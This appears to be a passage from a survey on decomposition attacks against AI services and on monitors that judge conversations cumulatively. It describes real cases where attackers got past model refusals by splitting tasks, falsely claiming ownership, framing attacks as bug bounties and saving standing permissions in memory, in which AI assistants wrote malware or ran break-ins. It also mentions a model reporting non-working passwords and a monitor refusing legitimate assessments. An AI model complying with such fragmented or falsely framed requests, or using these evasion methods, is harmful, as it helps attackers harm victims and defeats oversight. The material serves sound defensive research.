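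The reviewers approved 24.8% of the vulnerable changes on average. Approval rates ranged from 9.5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 38.2% for a version of Grok 4.20. When the reviewers could also search the rest of the application's code, the average fell to 16.4%.

Steinberg and Gal then changed the instructions for five reviewers. Each reviewer was ordinarily told to give a senior engineer's opinion of the change. Under the new instructions, it had to look for a way to attack the application and reject the change if it found one. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the rest of the code.

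| Reviewer | Approved, ordinary instructions | Approved, with access to all the code | Approved, told to look for attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

The new instructions improved every reviewer's results, though GPT 5.4 improved more when it was given all the code. Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model that costs about a tenth of a cent per review, improved the most. It had approved most of the vulnerable changes, but with the new instructions it caught 88.4% of them. Its results got worse when it was also given the rest of the code, perhaps because the extra material made it focus less on the change.

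A reviewer that always looks for attacks may also flag harmless changes. The small model wrongly rejected 4.6% of 608 changes that eight open-source projects had accepted in 2025. The rate was zero for two projects and 12% for another. If 10 of a company's 10,000 changes were malicious, the model would catch about nine and wrongly reject about 460. An engineer might accept that many false alarms if each led to a second look, but not if each automatically blocked a change. Steinberg and Gal didn't measure false alarms for the other four reviewers, so the table doesn't give a company enough information to choose one.

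They also didn't test the new instructions against an insider who knew about them. They say they selected the chains using reviewers with ordinary instructions, which may have favoured flaws that such reviewers overlook. An insider could use the same method to select tickets that a reviewer looking for attacks would miss.

Semgrep, a conventional tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns, flagged 43.7% of the combined changes. It found 24 of the 35 flaws in which untrusted data reaches a dangerous operation, but only 21 of the 59 in which the application's parts together follow unsafe logic. The second group is closer to the cloakroom problem, where no single order is unsafe.

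### Rejecting a change for the wrong reason

Steinberg and Gal counted a rejection as a detection, but a reviewer can reject a change for some other problem. The insider can then fix that problem and submit the change again with the real flaw still in it.

*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested code reviewers on 89 vulnerable changes and 50 harmless ones. Twelve of the vulnerable changes came from flaws that the researchers had found in widely used projects. Their own reviewer and CodeRabbit, a commercial one, each blocked ten of the twelve. Their reviewer identified the real flaw and gave evidence for it in all ten cases, while CodeRabbit did so in four. The comparison favours their reviewer because it had originally found these flaws, but CodeRabbit's other six rejections would still have led programmers to fix the wrong thing. The evidence for a flaw can also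 lie in code that the change doesn't touch, so a reviewer who reads only the change may be unable to identify it.

Newer models still make this mistake. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had left security flaws in large projects such as Firefox. A model got credit only if it explained the actual cause of the flaw. The best model, Grok 4.6, found 78.1% of the flaws, and the weakest found 32.5%. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws.

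These flaws were accidents, and each came from one change instead of a series of tickets. Even so, the results suggest that an insider could make a flaw harder to detect by spreading it over several files. The models found about seven in ten flaws whose cause lay in a single file, but fewer than four in ten when the cause was spread over five or more. The size of the change made little difference. The flaws may also have differed in other ways, so the number of files might matter less than these figures suggest.

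Tools designed for security review gave mixed results. OpenAI's tool lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's tool raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points but cost about ten times as much as an ordinary review.

### Inspecting the files an agent writes

A code review covers only the files submitted for it, but coding agents also write scripts, test data, logs and temporary files that may not be submitted. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026), a study from the Alan Turing Institute, found that harmful text can appear in a file that a coding agent generates instead of in its chat reply. To catch it, an operator has to inspect the files as well as the conversation.

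Inspecting each new file separately is still a part check. To make a cumulative check, the inspector needs to know which files belong together and which tasks produced them. Computer scientists call this record of where a file came from *provenance*.

*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that keeps such a record. For every action, the assistant notes the tool and its inputs, the time, the AI model, and the files read and written. It also stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents change. An inspector who finds a suspicious program could use the record to trace its components back to the tasks that produced them. The record has gaps, however. When the assistant passes work to a specialist agent, it reconstructs that agent's actions afterwards and may take the fingerprints some time after the files were written.

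An agent can also start a small script that reads and writes files without reporting it. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore built a recorder into the operating system, below the agent's own software. It marks the agent's running program and any programs it starts. When a marked program writes to a file, the mark passes to the file and then to any program that reads it. Renaming the file doesn't remove the mark.

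If one task writes a component and a separate program uses it two days later, the agent's own log may show no link between them, but the marks connect them through the file. In a controlled test, the recorder reconstructed such a chain that was missing from the ordinary log and slowed the test programs by 0.2% to 3.5%.

A program that reads one marked file becomes marked, and so does everything it writes afterwards, even if it doesn't use that file's contents. In a busy workspace, the marks could soon connect too many files to narrow the search. The recorder also doesn't assess intent. It can show a reviewer which pieces to read together, but the reviewer still has to recognise the flaw, and the reviewers in Steinberg and Gal's study often failed to do so even when they had all the pieces.

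Records also have to cover a long period to be useful. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real sessions with coding agents and found that 42% lasted more than 24 hours. Sixteen of the 45 sessions contained text that looked like passwords or other credentials, so a company that stores complete records has another set of secrets to protect.

Provenance records are most useful against the insider, because the company controls the computers, the repository and the tickets. A reviewer who receives the third ticket can look up earlier changes to the same code and judge them together. The records are less useful against a user building malware for himself, because he can copy each component to his own computer and switch off any recorder there.

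## Recorded cases in AI services, networks, file sharing and DNA orders

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log the user's prompts on the machine where they run. An attacker can switch off any recorder he notices on his own computer, but he may forget about these logs. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026 by Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, analysed a large collection of them from attackers' machines. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had exposed the logs online by accident.

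### What the attackers' logs contain

The users in the logs were writing malicious software, expanding criminal businesses or searching for security flaws. Cisco Talos found that some of them got around the models' safeguards by splitting risky work over several sessions and files and building the components slowly.

Simpler methods also worked. Users falsely claimed to own the system they were attacking, or described the attack as a hacking competition or a "bug bounty", a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Some saved a standing permission in the assistant's memory so that they wouldn't have to argue again in each session. The researchers found no sophisticated disguises and report that a plain claim to be allowed was enough "most of the time". They give no counts, so readers can't tell what share of users divided their work or how often a model accepted an excuse.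 Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* emphasizes division more than the original Cisco Talos post, which lists it as one method among several and describes ownership claims as one of the most common.

Some users did not try to hide the full task. One ran two very long sessions in which the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions, many of them attempts to watch live camera streams without an account. He called this a competition, but the sites were real. A single history contained nearly everything the assistant needed to recognise the purpose, so a cumulative check would have had plenty of evidence.

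Another user asked for a program that floods websites with traffic until they stop responding. He said he was testing the defences of his home network, and the assistant wrote the program. The assistant began to object only as he asked for changes and revealed that nearly 2,000 Android televisions were connecting to the program. By then he had a working basic version. The late objections still hindered him, because he understood little of the code and needed the assistant for every repair.

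A third user's logs covered 64 sessions of security testing, some of which may have been legitimate work for clients. The AI assistant refused some attacks and asked for written permission, but in other sessions it went ahead after he briefly claimed to own the site. When refusals are inconsistent, a user may get the whole job done without thinking much about how to divide it. The printer's assistant had a similar advantage when he could ask again for each tile the service refused.

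The clearest example of planned division is Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into computer systems without human help. Its makers divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and wrote 15 numbered playbooks, each for one stage. They gave no agent the overall aim and worded the instructions neutrally. Cisco Talos found evidence of several successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and almost no sign that a model had refused anything. Because the toolkit combined division with neutral wording, the case can't show how much each contributed.

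The collection also covers only people careless enough to leave their logs where others could find them, a bias that is hard to correct. People who spread a project over many accounts are probably more careful with their files too, so planned division may be more common among attackers than in these logs.

### An espionage campaign in small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into the systems of technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and named the group GTG-1002. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them.

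The group had built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as testing whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic says each job looked legitimate on its own and the agents lacked the wider context. The framework recorded progress, collected results from many sessions and used them to decide what to request next. The attackers' own software therefore combined the results, but Anthropic's service handled most of the work.

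The fragments in this case were actions rather than parts of a file, so a late flag allows more harm. An incomplete program may not run, but a spy partway through a break-in may already be reading the victim's documents.

The operators also told Claude, falsely, that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. Because there is no comparison in which the operators sent the same small jobs without the cover story, we cannot tell whether dividing the work would have been enough on its own.

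Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the practical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. The company says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. The volume and persistence of a divided attack can evidently reveal it even if the individual requests look ordinary. A slower attacker might have avoided detection for longer, but would have lost much of the benefit of automation.

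Claude sometimes gave the attackers passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

### One small improvement per account

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes how the company found a Russian-speaking programmer who divided his work on Windows malware across multiple ChatGPT accounts. He signed up for each account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation about one small improvement to his code, then abandoned it and opened another. He hid the malware in a copy of a popular tool for video game players.

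Despite these precautions, OpenAI detected and banned the accounts, and the company that hosted his code removed it. OpenAI found no evidence that the malware had spread widely. OpenAI credits a large-scale process for detecting cyber abuse but doesn't explain how the process connected the accounts.

The requests themselves may have helped OpenAI catch the programmer. One concerned exceptions to the computer's antivirus protection, and another concerned an alert that told him when he had a new victim. Each looked suspicious on its own. The case suggests that changing accounts doesn't reliably protect someone whose fragments look suspicious, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have caught a programmer whose every request was ordinary.

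OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes requests closer to that kind. ChatGPT refused another Russian-speaking operator's direct requests for malicious programs, so he asked for what OpenAI calls "building-block code". OpenAI believes he probably assembled the blocks into malware, but it couldn't confirm this because any assembly took place outside its service. He used only a few accounts and kept returning to the same code, which would have made his conversations easier to connect than the first programmer's.

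The same document covers a group of Korean-language accounts that each kept to a single subject, such as converting browser extensions or setting up private networks. The operators might have split the work this way to hide the overall project, or because each member of a team had one speciality. OpenAI doesn't claim to know the reason. It concluded that its models hadn't given any of these operators abilities they couldn't have found elsewhere.

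### Other models and other people's accounts

A company may also see only a fragment of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that his colleagues had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI also warns that attackers may use different AI models for different stages of their work, which leaves each company with an incomplete record.

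By June, OpenAI had banned two more groups of accounts, which were producing comments and cartoons for influence campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a strategy document in which one group planned to keep backup accounts and separate their activities so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. The plan covered posts on Facebook, and OpenAI gives no sign that either group divided its requests to ChatGPT to get past a refusal.

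The case with the most accounts involves a different kind of misuse, *distillation*, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. Companies can use it to copy abilities that a competitor spent heavily to develop. A single answer about algebra reveals almost nothing, so the copier needs an enormous number of answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The copier combines the answers by training the new model on them, entirely outside Anthropic's service.

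Attackers can also use accounts that belong to someone else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a criminal who stole a customer's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An operator that grouped requests by account would have attributed the thief's requests to the victim.

### Companies reporting on themselves

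Most of these accounts come from the companies whose models the attackers used. A company can report only the cases it detects, and it chooses which of those to publish. Anthropic says its September cases are the most notable and novel it found, rather than typical ones. It also says that the way of working it documented in GTG-1002 has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals. That statement is about attacks that AI agents carry out largely by themselves, so it can't be used to tell how many of the attackers divided tasks to avoid refusals.

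OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish the conversations, so outsiders have to trust their judgment that a particular fragment looked harmless. Both companies benefit from a reputation for catching misuse, and Cisco, which sells security products, benefits when customers worry about attacks. But the logs that Talos studied came from attackers' machines, not the AI companies' records, and they support the companies' claim that attackers divide their work. That finding is therefore fairly secure, though it is still unknown how often attackers do this and how often it succeeds.

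The cases also cover some kinds of artefact much better than others.

| What the attacker assembles | Recorded in real use with AI services | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious program | Yes | Cases from OpenAI and logs studied by Cisco Talos |
| A break-in carried out in small tasks | Yes | GTG-1002 and Hephaestus |
| A copy of a model's abilities | Yes | Cases from Anthropic |
| A security flaw added through a series of tickets | No well-documented case | Experiments with coding agents |
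| Harmful instructions combined from separate answers | No well-documented case | Experiments with answering models |
| A hateful series of images requested one by one | No well-documented case | Experiments with image services |

Two of the last three have close parallels outside AI services. In 2024, a software engineer discovered a hidden way into computers running XZ Utils, a compression program included in many versions of Linux. A contributor had spent about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer, then hidden parts of the malicious code in files that looked like test data. The build process combined them. Propagandists were also making hateful picture stories long before image models existed, as the German children's book of 1936 shows. Evidence that people are using AI services to make such things piece by piece is missing, perhaps partly because an operator that sees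 only harmless pieces has no case to report.

### A filter that forgets each packet

Network engineers dealt with fragments long before AI companies did. Data crosses the internet in packets, and when a packet is too large for some part of the route, a computer or router splits it into fragments. The receiving computer puts them back together.

A firewall controls which packets may enter a network, often by checking the *port number*, which indicates the program that should receive the data, such as a mail server. When a packet is split, normally only the first fragment contains the port number. A firewall that keeps no record of earlier fragments can therefore check the first one by port number, but not the rest.

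The theatre's post room would have the same trouble if a supplier split a long letter between three envelopes and wrote "For the wardrobe department" only on the first page. A clerk told to stop all post for that department could stop the first envelope. But if he forgot each envelope after handling it, he couldn't tell whether to stop the second and third.

*IP Fragmentation Considered Fragile*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8900, describes the choice this leaves a firewall. The firewall can accept all later fragments, which may let some attacks through, or block them all and lose legitimate traffic. The paper calls both options unattractive. An AI operator that checks each request alone faces a similar choice over fragments that look ordinary. It also doesn't know which requests are fragments, whereas every later packet fragment is marked as one and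 carries an identification number that it shares with the other fragments of the same packet.

A firewall can hold the fragments until the packet is complete and then inspect it. This takes memory, which an attacker can exhaust by sending many first fragments and never sending the rest, so the firewall has to discard incomplete packets after a time. Fragments of one packet may also travel by different routes, in which case no single firewall receives them all.

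Even an inspector that has every fragment can assemble them incorrectly. Ptacek and Newsham explained this problem in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), a study of systems that watch network traffic for attacks. Suppose two of the theatre's envelopes contain different versions of the letter's fifth line. The clerk keeps the version that arrives first, and the wardrobe department keeps the one that arrives last. The clerk therefore approves a different letter from the one the wardrobe department reads. Ptacek and Newsham found weaknesses of this general kind in all four commercial systems they tested.

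Engineers have responded mainly by removing the ambiguity. Since 2009, the standards for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, have required receiving computers to discard any packet whose fragments overlap. Other systems rewrite ambiguous traffic before passing it on, so that the inspecting system and the recipient interpret it the same way.

Checking a set of pictures as a whole also depends on the checker and the viewer using the same order. A checker that reads the images in order of file name will assess a different story if the viewer sees them in another order. Network engineers could address this problem by issuing a standard for everyone who reassembles packets, but an AI company can't set the order for a customer who joins the pieces by hand.

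### Unusable pieces of a film

File sharing raised a legal version of the problem. BitTorrent, a system for distributing large files, divides a film into many pieces, which users usually collect from one another. Users normally send others the pieces they have while they are still downloading the rest. A single piece may be impossible to play.

Mircom, a company that held rights in films, asked the Belgian internet provider Telenet to identify customers whose connections had been used to share them. A court in Antwerp asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether someone who uploads only unusable pieces of a film makes it available to the public, which European copyright law reserves to the rights holder. The Court of Justice gave its judgment in case C-597/19 in June 2021.

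The Court held that such a user does make the film available. It reasoned that the pieces are parts of the file that contains the film, and that other users can easily rebuild the file from the pieces on one another's computers. Even a user who never obtains the whole film helps make it possible for everybody in the group to get it. The Court therefore saw no need to prove that the user had downloaded a minimum amount. It also didn't matter that the software uploaded the pieces automatically, if the user had agreed to use it after being properly informed of how it worked.

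The fragment was useless on its own, but that was no defence, because the user had supplied it to a system designed to reassemble files. By contrast, a check of the fragment alone would have found nothing to watch.

The reasoning is harder to apply to an AI service. BitTorrent users share a small description of the file that lists a fingerprint for each piece, so anyone can confirm that a piece belongs to a particular film, and the piece has hardly any other use. A recipe for lemon curd comes with no such list, and evening-class students want it simply to make lemon curd. The judgment concerns the liability of people who upload pieces and doesn't require any service to detect them. Connecting fragments to people also affects their privacy, and the Court told national courts to make sure that a rights holder's request for customers' names is justified, proportionate and not abusive.

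### DNA orders divided over time or among suppliers

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for sequences that could contribute to a dangerous organism. A customer might try to avoid detection by splitting an order over time or among several suppliers. No publicly known attack has used this method, and the concern is based on policy analysis and controlled tests.

In 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a screening framework for suppliers that serve federally funded researchers. Under it, suppliers commit to screening orders, checking that customers who request sequences of concern have a legitimate purpose, reporting suspicious orders and keeping records. An executive order in May 2025 called for revising or replacing the framework. The British government issued broadly similar voluntary guidance in 2024.

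These measures begin with the individual order, but two of them also help when a customer divides his orders over time. Good records allow a supplier to compare a new order with the same customer's earlier ones, which is a cumulative check. Checking the customer helps even when a particular order reveals little, because a laboratory's identity, work and reasons for buying are the same whether it places one order or ten.

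One company's records don't include purchases from another, but a screening service shared by several suppliers could compare orders that no single supplier would see together. A less ambitious option is for suppliers to report suspicious customers to a common authority, which could notice when several companies had worried about the same person. This would help only if at least one order had looked suspicious.

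Suppliers have good reasons to hesitate to share order data. An order can reveal a customer's unpublished research or commercial plans, so a shared system would hold a valuable collection of secrets. Laboratories also commonly use several suppliers because of price or delivery times, and a system that treated every such customer as a suspect would produce many false alarms.

Cryptography can reduce the last problem. SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation, offers suppliers a screening service that compares orders with a list of hazards without revealing what the orders contain. But this secrecy also makes it hard to connect an order with one from the month before. To catch divided orders, the service would have to keep some protected record that allows comparison, and the suppliers would need to agree on how long to keep it, who may search it and how much suspicion justifies revealing a customer's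 name.

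## Monitors that judge a conversation as it accumulates

When a user sends every fragment in one conversation, an AI service already has the full history and can run a cumulative check at every turn. This makes its job easier than that of a DNA supplier, which needs help from other companies to see what a customer has ordered elsewhere. Several research groups have built monitors that run these cumulative checks.

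### Twelve tiles, one decision at a time

Suppose the picture service uses such a monitor on the printer's assistant. The monitor stores each request he makes and each tile he receives. When he makes a new request, the monitor adds it to the record, judges the whole record, and either lets the service answer or stops the conversation.

The assistant asks for the tiles from left to right and top to bottom, three to a row. Suppose also that the play's title, which the theatre most wants to keep secret, runs across the second row.

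| New tile | What the record shows | Effect of stopping here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A patch of grey sky | Refuses anybody who wants some sky |
| 2 or 3 | Neighbouring patches of sky | Refuses a designer who is making a banner |
| 4 | The piece directly below the first, so probably a grid | Ends the copying before the title appears |
| 6 | Two full rows, with a readable title | Protects the title at the last moment |
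| 7 to 12 | The rest of the poster | Comes too late to protect the title |

The monitor can first make a sensible decision at the fourth tile. A designer might want three neighbouring tiles of sky, but few people would then ask for the tile below the first. If the monitor waits until the twelfth tile, the assistant never gets the complete poster, but he will already have learned the title from the sixth tile.

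*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the *closure turn*, *t*\*, as the first turn at which delivering the reply would give a capable person enough information to achieve the harmful aim. Here, that is the sixth tile. A monitor that stops at turn *η* scores 1 if *η* = *t*\* and 0 if it stops later or never. The paper compares three rules for early stops, which give no credit, *η*/*t*\* or (*η*/*t*\*)². Stopping at the fourth tile therefore scores 0, 0.67 or 0.44, and stopping at the second scores 0, 0.33 or 0.11.

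If the monitor stops the assistant at the second tile, he loses nothing he was entitled to. But the penalty for stopping early makes sense, because at that point the monitor can't distinguish him from the designer.

### A small model with careful instructions

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested whether an inexpensive language model could judge a conversation as it accumulates in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They built DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 AI agent, image generation, and question-answering tasks, each with a version divided into harmless-looking steps. The divided tasks succeeded against GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in 87% of attempts on average.

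Their monitor is a small model with carefully written instructions that judges each new step together with the earlier ones. It achieved a defence success rate of 93%, better than Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and cut costs by 90% and delay by 50%. Pramod and colleagues later found further evidence that small models can do this work. They ran two monitors of this type on a model with only 2 billion parameters, and both scored a randomly chosen harmful task higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 90% of the time.

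An attacker can try to hide the steps of a harmful task among unrelated requests. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues report that their monitors remained robust when they added large numbers of random tasks and used automated methods to search for weaknesses. Pramod and colleagues, however, cite the same work as showing that padding with unrelated tasks makes harm harder to recognise. But the harmful steps stay in the record however many unrelated requests separate them, so the monitor still has the evidence it needs.

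The 93% figure depends on a generous scoring rule. According to Pramod and colleagues, DecomposedHarm gives credit for any flag at or before the step that makes the harmful aim achievable, so flagging a harmless first step would count as a success. They re-tested the monitor's instructions on the agent tasks by their own stricter standard, which excludes flags raised before the agent's first harmful commitment. With the plainest instructions, the monitor caught 94.4% of harmful tasks, but its first flag was well timed in only 13.6%. Telling the model to reason step by step raised the well-timed share to 26.1%.

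Most of the badly timed flags were again early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves, but some came shortly before that commitment. Accepting flags up to four messages early raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors Pramod and colleagues examined this way.

The method also did much worse when Shen and colleagues tested it on dialogues in which an automated attacker chose each question after reading the previous answer. For comparison, they included harmless dialogues on similar technical subjects. Running on GPT-5.2, the monitor missed 41.2% of the harmful dialogues and stopped 35.2% of the harmless ones. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it missed 83.1% of the harmful dialogues, though it stopped only 10.2% of the harmless ones. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' description of the defence as "surprisingly easy" therefore fits their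 own test but not the problem in general.

### Reading the reply before the user does

Shen and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to monitors that read only the user's questions. Suppose two journalists ask the theatre's chat assistant the same questions about next season's play. The assistant tells one that the casting is not public and tells the other that an actor will play a ghost. A monitor that reads only the questions cannot distinguish the two conversations, although only the second has revealed anything.

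Their own monitor, TurnGate, reads the dialogue so far, the new question, and the model's undelivered reply. It then either lets the reply through or blocks it and ends the conversation. TurnGate keeps the full dialogue rather than a summary, so it can compare the new reply with everything the user already has.

To train it, Shen and colleagues generated 8,000 harmful dialogues about chemistry and computer security, and 8,000 harmless ones that used similar vocabulary. An automated judge marked the closure turn in each harmful dialogue. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to copy the correct decisions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking at the closure turn and penalise it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless dialogue.

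| Monitor | Stopped at closure turn | Stopped early | Missed | Harmless dialogues stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reading questions only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading questions and replies | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| Small model trained on whole-dialogue labels | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 16.6% |

Even when GPT-5.2 could read the replies, it missed more than four times as many harmful dialogues as TurnGate, while stopping about as many harmless ones. A model trained only on whether each complete dialogue was harmful stopped most of the harmful ones too early, presumably because its training labels didn't mark when the harm occurred.

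TurnGate still stopped about one in six harmless dialogues, although these were deliberately difficult cases. It also worked less well on unfamiliar subjects. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of the harmful dialogues about computer security, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on computer security. When the automated attacker could change its approach after each block, it achieved 26% of its aims within five attempts and nearly 68% within 25.

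Shen and colleagues say that TurnGate adds negligible delay, but this covers only the monitor's running time. The service also has to hold back each reply until the monitor has read it. Sun and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads only requests can finish while the model is still processing the prompt, so it adds no visible delay.

*THRD* (2026) describes a compromise in which a monitor rates each reply after the service has sent it, then uses that rating when deciding about the next request. The rating doesn't delay the reply, but if the sixth tile reveals the title, the user already has that tile when the monitor rates it.

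### Keeping a ledger

Reading the whole history at every turn takes more and more computation as a conversation grows. If all messages are the same length, a part check of twelve messages reads 12, while a cumulative monitor reads 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78, counting repeats. For *n* messages the total is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, or 5,050 for a conversation of 100 messages. Pramod and colleagues say the difference is usually smaller in practice, partly because monitors don't run after every message.

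Long histories can also make a monitor less reliable. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of an AI agent that reads a woman's emails, works out what she owes her friends and pays them. In the harmful versions, the agent broke a rule, for example by paying the wrong person or splitting one prohibited payment into several smaller ones. The researchers lengthened some logs to more than 50,000 tokens by adding unrelated searches, then had monitors rate how suspicious each log was from 1 to 5.

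Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the longest harmful and harmless logs nearly the same average score. Above 30,000 tokens, the standard monitors could rate harmless logs as more suspicious than harmful ones, which is why the paper calls these monitors paranoid.

Yang and colleagues then split the task into two steps. One model read the full log and wrote a ledger, a neutral list of relevant facts such as the amount and recipient of each payment. A second model saw only the ledger and judged whether the facts showed a violation. On the longest logs, this widened the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless logs from about zero to more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation, though the weakest model improved little on the more complex ones. A ledger for the poster might list the position and contents of each tile, which would make the grid easy to see.

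The ledger had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers told the model that wrote it which kind of fact to extract for each violation. The ordinary monitor had only general instructions to look for concerning behaviour. An operator usually doesn't know in advance which facts will matter. For example, a ledger that recorded what each tile showed but not its position would omit the best evidence against the printer's assistant.

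Both methods had trouble with split payments, the violation most like a decomposition attack. As the ordinary monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess any split-payment log of up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it treated the task as a request for help with money laundering. The neutral ledger prevented these refusals, but it sometimes made the payments look so ordinary that the second model scored them low.

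| Design | What it keeps | What it judges | When it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' monitor | The requests so far | Whether they add up to a harmful aim | As each request arrives |
| TurnGate | The full dialogue | Whether the new reply would supply enough information for harm | Before the service delivers the reply |
| THRD | The dialogue and a rating of the previous reply | Whether the conversation is moving towards harm | At each turn, without waiting for a rating of the new reply |
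| Ledger in *Paranoid Monitors* | Selected facts from an agent's log | Whether the facts break a rule | After reading the whole log |

Other tests suggest that condensing the history helps only if the judge is capable. Pramod and colleagues had one step quote the relevant parts of a conversation and another score the quotations. The first flag was well timed in 49.5% of harmful cases, the best result among their monitors. Shen and colleagues gave summaries of their dialogues to two specialised guard models. Llama Guard 3 missed 99.0% of harmful dialogues with the summaries and 99.8% without them, while Qwen's guard model did slightly worse with the summaries.

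Conversation length affects some monitors more than others. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested sessions of 2 to 64 turns and found that two of seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Their results on short sessions didn't predict this, so an operator has to test its own monitor on conversations as long as those its users have.

Some monitors reduce the history to a single number. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticises this approach and cites an analysis showing that averaging the risk at each turn can't be sufficient. If every tile scores 0.05 alone, twelve tiles average 0.05, the same as twelve unrelated harmless requests. Giving older messages less weight creates another weakness. If a score loses a tenth of its weight with every new message, a tile counts for only 12% of its original value after twenty harmless messages.

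### False alarms in a million sessions

Suppose a service handles a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor that Leng and colleagues built for hateful picture stories had a recall of 97.3% and a false-positive rate of 1.82%. At those rates, the results would be:

- harmful sessions caught: 0.973 × 100 ≈ 97
- harmless sessions flagged: 0.0182 × 999,900 ≈ 18,200

Only about one flag in 188 would be correct. Reviewing all the flags would take about 1,500 hours at five minutes each. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

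Ordinary traffic might produce far fewer false alarms, because the harmless stories in that test were designed to resemble the hateful ones. If only 2% of real sessions resembled hateful ones that closely and the monitor never flagged the rest, it would raise about 360 false alarms instead of 18,200. Nobody has measured this share, so the example only illustrates how much the number of false alarms depends on the traffic.

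Leng and colleagues tested 110 harmless sessions, too few to show that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* harmless sessions, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3/*n*. An operator would therefore need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 0.01%.

An operator also can't always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold. Leng and colleagues' monitor outputs only yes or no, so it has no threshold. Pramod and colleagues tried a scoring design that gave the highest possible score to about a quarter of harmless conversations, so any threshold that flagged anything would also flag those.

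Pramod and colleagues also found that monitors often flag conversations in which the assistant has already refused. They took harmful conversations and replaced the assistant's first harmful commitment with a refusal. Monitors meant to judge the assistant's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations on most models. The researchers count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed, although an operator might still want to know that a user had tried.

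### Sending flags to a second check

*SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, notes that a monitor can update its risk estimate at each turn and send the conversation for review once the evidence reaches a set level. An operator can accept many more false alarms if a flag leads only to a closer look, as with Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage classifiers.

Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the harmful sessions it receives and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones.

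| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the monitor | 97 | 18,200 | About 1 in 188 |
| Confirmed by the second check | 88 | 182 | About 1 in 3 |

Human reviewers would then have about 270 sessions to read, which would take 22 or 23 hours at five minutes each. But about ten harmful sessions that the monitor had flagged would get through.

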